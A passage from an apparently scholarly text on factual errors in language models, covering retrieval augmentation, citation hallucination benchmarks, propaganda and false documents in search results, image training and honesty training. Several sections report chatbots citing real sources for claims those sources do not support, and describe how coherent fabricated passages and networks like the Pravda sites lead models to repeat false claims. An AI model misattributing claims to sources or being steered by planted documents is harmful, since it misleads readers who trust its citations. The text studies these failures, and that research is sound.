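With retrieval augmentation, a chatbot can use a search tool to look up the Moon landings before it answers a question about them. This changes what the model reads but not its parameters, unlike training that rewards a model for claims that retrieved evidence supports. Under all three accounts of error, retrieval should help with dates and similar facts, so an improvement can't show which account is right, and the errors that remain are more informative.

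### How retrieval works

In the standard version of retrieval, software splits a collection of documents into passages and turns each passage into a vector, so that passages with similar content lie close together. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too and gives the model the question along with the few closest passages. The model then predicts tokens as usual. If q is the question and D is the set of passages, the model gives each possible answer y the probability P(y | q, D) instead of P(y | q). The passages shift these probabilities, but the model can still answer from memory or misread the passages.

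*SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of retrieval systems, describes several weaknesses of searching only once. If the search returns irrelevant passages, the model cannot search again for better ones. Models also tend to overlook facts in the middle of a long input. And some questions take two searches. To find out which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*, a system must first learn that the star was Christina Applegate and then look up her role.

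Newer systems leave these decisions to the model. At each step it can search, reason about what it has found, use another tool, or stop and answer. The software adds each result to a working memory, which the model uses to choose its next step. Mishra and colleagues call such systems agentic. They can recover from a bad search, but they can also carry an early mistake through every later step.

### A link to the facts, or more text?

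Friedrich Merz became German chancellor in May 2025, so a model whose training text ends before then cannot have learned this from it. But if a reporter watches the vote and writes an article, and a search finds it, a causal chain runs from the vote through the reporter and the article to the model's answer. An externalist about reference can call this a new link to the facts. An article may also help the model refer to a person its training text never mentions by passing on the name, just as a short text about Peano passed that name on to the logic student Luke.

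On the opposing view, retrieval only gives the model more text. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a database entry as another representation that needs its own connection to the world. An inferentialist can reply that more text is what the model needed. The sentence "Merz was elected chancellor last month" in a retrieved article is a premise that supports "Merz is the chancellor". If the article comes from a reliable newspaper, the model is also entitled to that premise, much as Ana's report entitles Ben to a claim about an apple he hasn't seen.

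Both descriptions can be true of the same article, but they differ over where to look when an answer is wrong. On the causal description, we would check where the article came from, since a forged article has no link to the vote, however carefully the model reads it. We would look instead at what the model does with the article if we used the inferential description.

A forgery can also match a genuine report word for word, and the model would then give the same answer from either. The model can't inspect the causal chain behind a document, so it can only weigh other claims, such as claims about who published it and whether other sources confirm it. That favours the inferentialist. But as the referentialist argues, a newspaper's reports are reliable because its reporters witnessed the events or spoke to people who did.

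### When the documents contain the answer

If a system with search gives a wrong answer, either the search failed or the model misused what the search found. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates these two causes. It defines documents as sufficient if together they contain enough information for a definite and plausible answer to the question.

Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. A document that says only "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. Inconclusive or contradictory documents count as insufficient. A document that puts Ali in the wrong country would still be sufficient, because the definition concerns only which answer the documents support, not whether it is true.

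The researchers started with 115 questions and sets of documents that people had labelled as sufficient or insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, matched 93% of these labels when given instructions and one worked example, so they used it to label three larger collections of questions. One collection covered recent events, and questions in the other two often required combining several facts. In Musique, one of those two, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient documents.

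Retrieval made the models more accurate overall, but it also made them less likely to abstain.

| | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

A model should abstain less when it is given the answer, so the drop in abstention is not itself a fault. But Gemini made no errors when it declined every question, and it made some when it had documents. Joren and colleagues suggest that any accompanying text, relevant or not, makes models more confident. The statistical account may explain why. If the documents that came with questions in post-training usually contained the answer, a model would learn to answer whenever it was given documents.

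With sufficient documents, the larger models usually answered correctly. When they didn't, they tended to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. With insufficient documents, the models more often answered wrongly or abstained. Claude then abstained more than Gemini and GPT-4o, but it also got fewer questions right. Gemma 2, a smaller Google model, gave far more wrong answers than the others on most of the questions.

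Even with insufficient documents, the leading models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time. They could recall some answers from training and guess others, such as whether there would be a total eclipse in the United States that year. Other answers combined information from the documents with information from training. For the question about *Claudine's Return*, the documents listed the actresses but not their television roles, which a model could supply if it had learned about the sitcom.

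Some of the errors recorded with sufficient documents came from the evaluation rather than the model. The answer key sometimes disagreed with the documents, so a model that reported them faithfully was marked wrong, and some documents had probably been mislabeled as sufficient. In other cases the model failed to combine facts from different passages or to do the arithmetic. Often the researchers couldn't tell what had gone wrong.

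These errors count against the idea that a text-trained model makes mistakes mainly because it lacks a link to the facts. Where the documents were accurate, they supplied as much of a link as documents can, but the model still failed to infer the right answer from them. The errors also pose some difficulty for the inferentialist, because combining two stated facts is the kind of skill that a model is supposed to learn from text.

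A model that abstains whenever its documents are insufficient loses the correct answers it would otherwise have given. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence to decide when it should answer. Among the answers the models gave, this raised the share that were correct by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. They also trained models on examples in which the right response was "I don't know", but those models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

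### The same model with and without search

The models in that study date from 2024. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including two that they tested both with and without web search. They wrote or collected 950 questions about law, medicine, academic research and programming, chosen to require details that rarely appear in training text. Another language model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested models had to cite a source for every factual claim.

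For all subjects except programming, an automated judge split the answers into claims and looked up the cited sources, in full where it could. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source did not exist or did not support it. In one example, a model cited a real paper about the SimpleQA test for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the answers to the test's questions should not change over time.

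The table gives the percentage of claims that failed, except for programming, where it gives the percentage of answers that included a made-up package, function or installation command.

| | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
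| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| **Average** | **53.8** | **38.2** | **60.0** | **30.2** |

Search halved the average rate for Claude and cut it by less than a third for GPT-5.2. It did not help GPT-5.2 with legal cases or Claude with programming.

On the research questions, Fan and colleagues also counted bad references separately from sources that didn't support the claim. With search, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. But the cited source still didn't support the claim in 51.6% of cases for GPT-5.2, down from 73.8%, and in 29.5% for Claude, down from 83.9%. So with search the models mostly cited real works, but often for claims that those works don't contain.

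Part of the problem was that the models couldn't open PDF files from their search results, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Claude cited more encyclopaedias, which Fan and colleagues think probably explains the gap between the two. Claude's lower rate may therefore be due more to citing sources that were easier to open than to reading them more carefully.

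These figures measure whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. A true claim with an invented reference counts as a hallucination, while a false claim that matches an unreliable web page does not. Search makes it much easier to find a real reference, so the table probably overstates how much search improved the models' factual reliability. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human readers 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while two human readers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

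Search works much better on short questions with a single answer. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, which is close to the maximum because about 3% of the test's questions or answers are faulty. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that, on another set of tests, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 30.6% of questions correctly from memory and 73.2% with search. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with search. The memory and search tests used different questions, so the differences between these scores are only a rough guide to what search adds.

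A model that chooses when to search also has to detect when it needs to. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models about invented artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models tended to decline questions about the invented items but give wrong answers about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure item leaves enough of a trace in the training text to make a guess more likely. If the same trace also makes a search less likely, a model will tend to skip searches when it has some information but not enough.

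### Legal research tools

Lawyers were among the first to use retrieval in work where mistakes have serious consequences. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters research tools that search databases of legal documents before answering. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without such a database but far more often than a lawyer could accept.

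Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from that study, so their results partly show whether reliability has improved. With search, about a third of the legal claims made by GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 still failed. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the newer ones count claims instead of whole answers and come from general chatbots searching the open web. But they suggest that stronger models and web search had not made legal citations dependable by early 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have released better models since then.

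In one of the questions, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse, and a witness wants to testify that, the night before the crime, the mechanic mentioned a plan to visit his mother in a city 1,000 miles away. The model must decide whether this testimony is admissible. A search can find the rules on repeating what someone said outside court, but the model still has to work out whether they allow a remark about the speaker's own plans.

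### False and conflicting documents

In a 2024 study, Jian Xie and colleagues gave language models passages that contradicted the models' original answers. The models often kept those answers when the researchers had only replaced the right name in a passage with a wrong one. But they usually accepted a wrong answer when a language model had written a coherent passage supporting it, and a false passage is as easy to make coherent as a true one. When given passages on both sides, the models tended to favour the one that agreed with their memory.

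People who spread propaganda can exploit this. Euronews (2025) describes a test by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard asked chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The claim came from a fabricated report that imitated a Romanian news outlet and included AI-generated audio of Grosu's voice. Six chatbots, including Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, repeated the claim as fact. Several linked to sites in the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. Such sites republish the same material, so agreement among ten of them is no better evidence than a report from one.

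In January 2026, 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Results looked better by the summer, at least for state propaganda. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked popular chatbots and search engines 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. NPR concluded that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". The two tests used different claims, so they don't show how much the chatbots improved.

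Another company, Forum AI, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) adds that 35% of the answers about foreign policy cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT, with ChatGPT at 51% and Grok at 44%. These citations are not necessarily errors, since a state outlet can be right. But the answers with the most impressive citations were also the most likely to contain factual errors, so a reader who treats a list of references as a sign that the chatbot's claim is justified would be misled.

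Better sources seem to help. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), had 15 models rate more than 6,000 claims that the American organisation PolitiFact had already checked. The models had to match PolitiFact's rating for each claim, on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They did poorly even when they could reason at length and search the web, as Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* explains, and improved when the researchers gave them selected fact-checking material. Such material can nearly reveal the correct rating, so the improvement partly reflects an easier task. Still, it suggests that the models could judge many of these claims once someone else had found the right evidence.

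### Answers that change from day to day

In 2025, search often failed to correct AI assistants' outdated information about who held an office. As part of an international study of these assistants, the German broadcaster DW found accuracy problems in 29% of their answers to its questions. One assistant named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him, and another named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had taken over. An old article naming Scholz as chancellor was accurate when it appeared, so a model that relies on it needs to take its date into account.

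For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. It assessed the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But some answers presented outdated rules or figures as current, and others described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it.

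As the report's title indicates, a chatbot could also get a question wrong one day and right the next. In a handful of cases the inconsistency was severe, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. An overnight change could come from different search results, randomness in how a model picks its words, or an update by the developer. Full Fact tested finished products, so its results don't separate these causes. Asking again on another day would expose some unreliable answers, but not errors that the chatbot repeats.

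Full Fact (2026) asked AI chatbots about fake images and false stories that were circulating online. More than one model gave false information both before and after the charity published its own articles on them. There may have been no reliable document for a search to find before publication, but afterwards the chatbots either didn't find Full Fact's articles or gave more weight to something else.

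### Recency, the source and the model's use of it

Retrieval leads to a correct answer if the search finds documents that contain an answer, that answer is true, and the model reports it properly. Let s, t and u be the probabilities of these three steps, each given that the previous ones succeeded. Let m be the probability that the model is right anyway when the documents are insufficient. If we ignore lucky mistakes, then

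accuracy = s × t × u + (1 − s) × m

Suppose s = 0.9, t = 0.95, u = 0.8 and m = 0.4. The system then answers 72% of questions correctly. Removing every false document would raise accuracy to 76% if the other numbers stayed the same. If the model instead used its documents properly 95% of the time rather than 80%, accuracy would rise from 72% to 85%. Removing false documents would help more if the collection contained more of them.

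Recency affects both s and t. A recent document may be the model's only source on an event that happened after its training text ended, and an old document about a chancellor may now be false. The short questions in SimpleQA have answers that don't change and that reliable pages state plainly, so all three probabilities are high and retrieval achieves most of what its supporters hope for.

Source quality seems to be the main limit for news that somebody has an interest in falsifying, as the fake report about Grosu illustrates. For detailed questions about law, medicine and research, the main limit seems to be how well the model uses its sources, including whether it can open them. The HalluHard results are the best evidence for this, because with search nearly all the references were real but many of the claims were still unsupported.

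The referentialist's causal link enters this formula through t, since documents are reliably true only if their authors had some connection with the facts. The inferentialist's concern enters mainly through u. Because t and u are multiplied, neither can make up for the other's absence. But the model doesn't need a causal link of its own. A model that has never observed an election can report last week's result correctly if officials counted the votes, a newspaper published the count, and the model reads the right column.

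## Whether training on images makes a model's claims more accurate

Search lets a model report an election that other people observed. A strict referentialist can accept this for vote counts but still hold that a model needs some perceptual contact with things to be reliable about how they look or fit together in space. Training on images provides a limited form of this contact, the sensorimotor grounding described earlier. If such contact matters, a model trained on images should answer text questions better than an otherwise identical model trained without them, and the gap should be largest for questions about appearance.

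*Symbols and grounding in large language models* applies similar reasoning to language models as models of the human mind. If a grounded and an ungrounded system don't measurably differ, it is hard to argue that grounding matters for the task. A difference is harder to interpret, because pictures add information as well as grounding.

### The same text, with and without pictures

Most open-weight models that accept images began as text-only models. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Arana, Etxaniz and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Developers attach an image encoder such as CLIP to a finished language model and train a connector, which converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can process. They then train the connector and the language model together on questions and answers about pictures. Anyone can compare the result with the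 original language model, but the comparison is slightly unfair because the new model has also been trained on more text.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, avoided this problem by training pairs of models from scratch. Both models in a pair processed the same 325 billion tokens of training data in the same order. About three-quarters of the data was ordinary text, and the rest was pictures with accompanying text. One model received the pictures, while the other received the same accompanying text with identical blank filler in place of every picture. The researchers trained pairs at six sizes, the largest of which uses 3 billion parameters per token.

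Pictures helped the models predict the words that came with them, and the benefit grew with computation. The pictures made almost no difference to how well the models predicted ordinary text. The table gives scores for the largest pair of models on text-only tests.

| Test | Trained with pictures | Trained with blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 57.9% | 56.7% |
| Questions typed into a search engine (Natural Questions) | 23.6% | 23.7% |
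| Everyday physical problems (PIQA) | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Spatial reasoning, average | 44.3% | 39.9% |
| Coloured objects in a described scene | 54.9% | 39.6% |
| Planning how to stack blocks | 27.6% | 21.0% |

The small gap in trivia scores means little. Models trained with images were ahead on TriviaQA at four of the six model sizes and on Natural Questions at three. A single model's score on Natural Questions could change by more than two points from one check to the next during training.

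The advantage in spatial reasoning is probably real, since it appeared at five of the six model sizes, but its magnitude is uncertain. Wu and colleagues trained each model only once, and the gap for the largest pair grew from 2.4 to 4.4 points between the last two checks. The benefit was most consistent in tasks that require tracking where things are, such as following a route or building a tower of blocks.

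Those tasks put nearly all the relevant facts in the question. A model that plans a tower badly has reasoned badly about the scene described, and needn't have any false beliefs about the world. The spatial test that depends most on knowledge of the world is about how to achieve everyday physical goals. On that test, the average benefit of pictures over the course of training was close to zero, although the model with pictures finished slightly ahead. None of the tests was devoted to how real things look, where the referentialist expects the largest difference.

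### Using what a model already knows

Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, compared seven vision-language models with the text-only models they were built from. The researchers gave the models text descriptions of scenes, with no images, and asked questions such as whether a scene with a dog on a surfboard contained any mammals. A model got credit only if it also said no to four wrong categories, such as fruit. Six of the seven vision-language models beat their text-only originals.

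When the researchers asked directly whether a cat is an animal, or whether it is a vehicle, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The vectors for these categories were also arranged in nearly the same way in both models of each pair. Qin and colleagues conclude that training on images improved how models use their knowledge of categories but hardly changed the knowledge itself. This resembles the finding that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored many facts they couldn't recall without reasoning first. Better use of stored knowledge can still make answers more accurate, so the result gives the referentialist some support, though less than the argument about dictionaries and octopuses seemed to offer.

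In the pair that the researchers studied most closely, the vision-language model did better on categories whose members look alike, such as horses and other equines, than on broad ones such as animals. This suggests that the pictures contributed to the improvement. But the vision-language models' additional training also included text about pictures, and the study's results can't show how much of the improvement came from that text.

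### Ratings of sight, touch and movement

Researchers can also look for an effect of missing senses by comparing models' associations with people's. Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate words, for instance by how strongly they experience the thing through touch or smell, or how much they use their hands with it. Qihui Xu and colleagues asked language models for the same ratings in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an early version of their study. The models' ratings were close to people's for emotion and for how easy a word is to visualise, but much less close for the senses and movement.

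The published version (2025) found that models trained on images came closer to people's visual ratings. In their commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) welcome this use of language models to separate what language and the senses contribute to human concepts.

A referentialist would predict this pattern, but the ratings record people's associations with a thing rather than facts about it. A model that underestimates how much people associate guitars with their hands may still describe accurately how to play one. The gap also seems to narrow without new contact with the world. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which training models on some of the human ratings substantially improved their performance. Text-only models can also learn something about appearance. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites 2021 work in which they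 recovered part of the structure of perceived colour, such as which colours people see as similar.

### Removing a direction that comes from images

The spatial advantage could come from something image training builds inside a model. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for it by removing part of the models' internal activity while the models answered text questions.

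The researchers averaged a model's vectors for text and its vectors for images, then took the direction that leads from one average to the other:

v = (μ_text − μ_image) / |μ_text − μ_image|

As the model processed a question, they took each internal state h at a chosen layer and removed the part that lay along this direction:

h → h − (h · v) v

In Chameleon-7B, a Meta model that handles both text and images, this lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a task that asks whether walking instructions lead back to the start. It raised accuracy by 5.6 points on a task that asks whether expressions such as "not (true and false)" are true. None of the 101 random directions the researchers tried had a comparable effect. Nine of the ten model configurations showed a similar pattern, and the tenth did once the researchers estimated the direction differently.

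Image training seems to have introduced this structure in Chameleon, because removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a comparable text-only model, lowered its score on the walking task by only 2 points. But when the researchers took a direction from a vision-language Qwen model and removed it from Qwen2.5-7B, its text-only counterpart, scores fell 18.5 points more on spatial tasks than on logical ones. So training on text alone can produce similar structure, and in the Qwen family image training apparently strengthened what was already there.

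The experiment shows that these models rely on the direction when they reason about space, but not that they would have reasoned worse if they had never been trained on images. Disrupting a method that one model relies on can hurt its performance even if other models can do the same task without that method. The models that Wu and colleagues trained with blanks also solved spatial problems, though somewhat fewer.

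Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, hardly changed, which is the most relevant result for factual reliability. The direction doesn't seem necessary for answering questions about law or history. The intervention was less selective in one model, BAGEL, where it also lowered the score on school mathematics by 53.6 points.

### Skills that stay with their format

Learning to read something in a picture may not help a model read the same thing in text. In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this with boards from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They gave models each board either as a picture or as a grid of characters with the same information. One task was to give the row and column of a marked cell.

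The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions about boards shown as pictures. In a second run, which they call the text-twin control, they started again from the original model and trained it on the same questions with the boards written as text.

| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | Cells located from pictures | Cells located from text |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2% | 24.6% |
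| After training on pictures | 100.0% | 25.8% |
| After training on text | 20.8% | 100.0% |

Both runs taught the model what rows and columns are and how to write the answer, yet neither helped much with the other format. Training on pictures also updated the language model that processes both formats, so the skill could have carried over. The result comes from one small model on one narrow task, which involves reading a board rather than recalling facts. Still, it counts against the assumption that whatever a model learns from images will automatically improve what it writes about the same subject.

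Facts do seem to carry over when a model is trained on them in several formats at once. In *Multimodal View Training*, Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on questions and answers about invented authors, presenting each question as text, as speech and as a picture of the printed words, always with the same answer. On reworded text questions, the model's answers contained 57.5% of the expected wording, compared with 42.3% after training on text alone.

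The gain seems to come from variety, since a model trained on a fact in several forms depends less on the exact wording of any one of them. It can't come from perceptual contact, because the authors are fictional and the pictures show only print. Paraphrasing the questions in ordinary text had nearly the same effect, at 54.6%, and combining the two methods raised the figure to 73.9%. If adding pictures improved a model's recall, a developer would therefore need to rule out variety before attributing the gain to contact with the world.

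### What pictures can cost

In many comparisons, models got worse at text after training on images. Qin and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found more evidence that such training lowers text-only scores than that it raises them. For instance, Molmo, a vision-language model built on a Qwen language model, did worse than the original on text tests such as MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. But an earlier model, FLAVA, gained about 8 points on a set of language tasks.

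*Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that the language skills of very small models declined late in their training on images. Blending in the parameters of a text-only model helped them keep those skills.

At least part of the loss from adding images comes from limited computation. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), an earlier paper from the team behind *More Than Seeing*, reports that adding visual data at a fixed amount of computation makes learning from text less efficient, and that more computation can make up for this. When the team later kept the text constant and varied only the images, text performance stayed the same overall. Images can take the place of text that would have taught a model more facts, but they probably don't damage what it knows.

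### False statements about a picture in plain view

A model given a photograph has all the grounding in the scene that a photograph can provide, so its mistakes about the photograph are a fairly direct test of whether grounding is enough to make its claims accurate.

In 2025, An Vo and colleagues altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, and asked leading models to count. The models usually gave the normal number and were right only about 17% of the time. Similarly, a model describing a laid table may mention a fork that isn't there, because forks usually sit beside plates. The statistical account explains these errors well, since the models reported what was most common in their training data instead of what was in the picture. An inferentialist who follows Brandom would say that the models should have let the picture override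 their expectations, just as Ana, looking at a green apple, should trust what she sees over her expectation that apples of that variety are red.

Newer models still do poorly on some visual tasks. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, and models with better overall scores weren't always better at a given skill. Before the researchers added results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, there were 461 questions out of 2,876 (16%) that none of the eight models answered correctly in any of three attempts. Because these models differ so much, their shared failures suggest a common limitation rather than a flaw in one design.

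*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 errors that 24 models made on a different set of visual tasks. It attributed 53% to perception, 41% to things the picture only implied, such as what had happened just before, and only 5% to faulty logic. The two most common mistakes were missing a decisive visual clue and misidentifying an object or person. These percentages are shares of the errors, not error rates, and they depend on which tasks the researchers chose.

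The Sokoban experiments show how misreading a picture can lead to a false claim. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version of the model that reasons before answering, correctly predicted the result of a single move 81% of the time when given the board as text and 50% when given a picture. In 78% of its wrong answers about pictures, it had also misplaced the player, so it was often applying the rules correctly to a misread board. Training only the parts of the model that process images, while leaving the language model unchanged, raised its accuracy from pictures to 89%. Stronger models lose much less accuracy when they work from pictures. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 located 90% of cells from pictures and 99% from text, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash located 97% and 100%.

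These models were at least as accurate when given a written description of a board as when given a picture of it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's errors come mainly from working with words. In *VOLD* (2025), training a vision-language model on text alone improved its score on a test of hallucination about images from 46.3 to 49.8, although on another test its perception got worse as its reasoning improved.

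### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind can learn about colour only indirectly, mostly from what others say and write. In 2021, Judy Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults about the colours of ordinary objects. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two cars, and gave similar explanations. They also made similar inferences about invented objects that nobody could have described to them.

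Two years earlier, Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny had compared what blind and sighted people know about how animals look. The groups agreed fairly well on size, shape and skin texture, but not on colour. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, we would expect them to do well on colour, because sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words. The pattern of disagreement suggested that the blind participants worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. They tended to judge, for instance, that bats have the texture of mammals and the shape of birds.

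This is among the best examples an inferentialist could cite of knowledge about appearance without perception. The gaps in that knowledge are also where the statistical account would predict them. Without seeing a stop sign, a person can't work out whether it is red or orange from anything else they know about stop signs. The colour is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday, so they have to be told it, and sighted people seldom have a reason to mention facts like the yellowness of bananas.

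A referentialist can correctly reply that the blind participants had plenty of contact with the world through their other senses, which a text-only model lacks. This limits the comparison. But a large model was trained on far more words than anyone could hear in a lifetime, including many mentions of yellow bananas. It may well state more arbitrary colour facts correctly than a person born blind could, yet be worse at explaining why things have the colours they do.

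### The missing experiment

The evidence about names, dates and events is limited. Wu and colleagues found no clear benefit from training on images on two tests of general knowledge, but those tests counted only correct answers, so they didn't measure whether the images made a model more inclined to guess or to abstain. There is little reason to expect a benefit, because a photograph of Adam Kalai doesn't show when his birthday is unless the date is written in it, and then the model is getting the date from text.

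None of these studies measured how often otherwise identical models, trained with and without pictures, make false claims about how things look. A proper test would also include the model proposed earlier, which learns from written descriptions instead of pictures. Researchers would ask all three models text-only questions about appearance and about dates, matched for how often the training text states the answers, and record wrong answers and abstentions separately.

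Real photographs make this difficult, because no description captures everything in them. Computer-generated drawings would solve the problem, as the Sokoban boards do, because a program can list every detail it draws. Researchers could invent several thousand birds, show one model the drawings, give another the complete descriptions equally often, and then ask both in words what colour a particular bird's legs are.

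## What honesty training changes, and where its standard of truth comes from

Claude and Gemini models both accept pictures as well as text, but they differ greatly in how often they assert falsehoods. On the current version of Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, answering 68% of questions correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Carbon has the highest net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), with 54 to Fable's 46.

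We can work out counts per 100 questions from these figures. Fable got 68 right and had a net score of 46, so it got 22 wrong. For Carbon, let c be the number right and i the number wrong. Then c − i = 54 and i = 0.11 × (100 − c), so c is about 59 and i about 5. Argon is not among the top three on net score, so its net score was at most 46 and it can't have got more than about 49 right.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
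|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 | At most 49 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 | About 2 |
| Declined or partially correct | 10 | 37 | At least 49 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% | 4% |

(Carbon's counts add up to 101 because of rounding.) Fable gave about nine more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. If these extra answers were all to questions that Carbon declined, Fable got about a third of them right. The two models therefore look much like the bold and cautious models in the earlier example, except that Fable may also have learned more facts.

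### Grounding or a policy on when to answer

A difference in grounding is unlikely to explain this gap. Anthropic and Google both train models on pictures, and a picture rarely helps with a question such as the heating value of coal coke. Better grounding should also produce more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but Fable gave more of both.

Two of Google's older models allow a closer comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accepts text, images, audio and video according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, replaced Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026. An earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard lists nearly the same accuracy for the two models, 55% and 56%. But The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the newer model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower, which means about 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions.

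If Gemini 3.1 Pro had declined those extra questions at random, it would have lost about nine right answers. It must have declined mostly where it would have been wrong, so it had some information about which of its answers were likely to be right. Google changed how the model used its knowledge, or how well its confidence matched that knowledge, without adding many facts.

A change in the hallucination rate can also exaggerate a change in behaviour. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that, on the previous version of the test, the rate rose from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1, while accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones. The rise in the rate looks large because the rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model didn't get right, which were about a third of the total.

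Learning when to answer doesn't give a model facts it lacks. Artificial Analysis (2026) finds that accuracy is strongly correlated with size among open-weight models. But when Jackson and colleagues launched the benchmark, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored higher on its index than larger Kimi K2 models because it hallucinated less.

Developers now have some incentive to improve this policy. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience contributes 15 of the 100 points in the company's overall ranking of models, ten for accuracy and five for avoiding hallucination. By that formula, Carbon earns about 10.3 of the 15 points and Fable 8.4, while a model that declined every question would earn 5.

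### Rewards for abstaining

Honesty training aims to make a model assert only what it has good reason to believe, and admit what it does not know. The most direct method is reinforcement learning that penalizes errors. The model writes several responses to a question. Software gives each one a reward, then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

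Terven and colleagues used a reward that depends on a confidence threshold τ stated in the question. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong answer scores −τ, and "IDK" scores 0, so answering has a higher expected reward than "IDK" only if the chance of being right exceeds τ. With τ = 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85.

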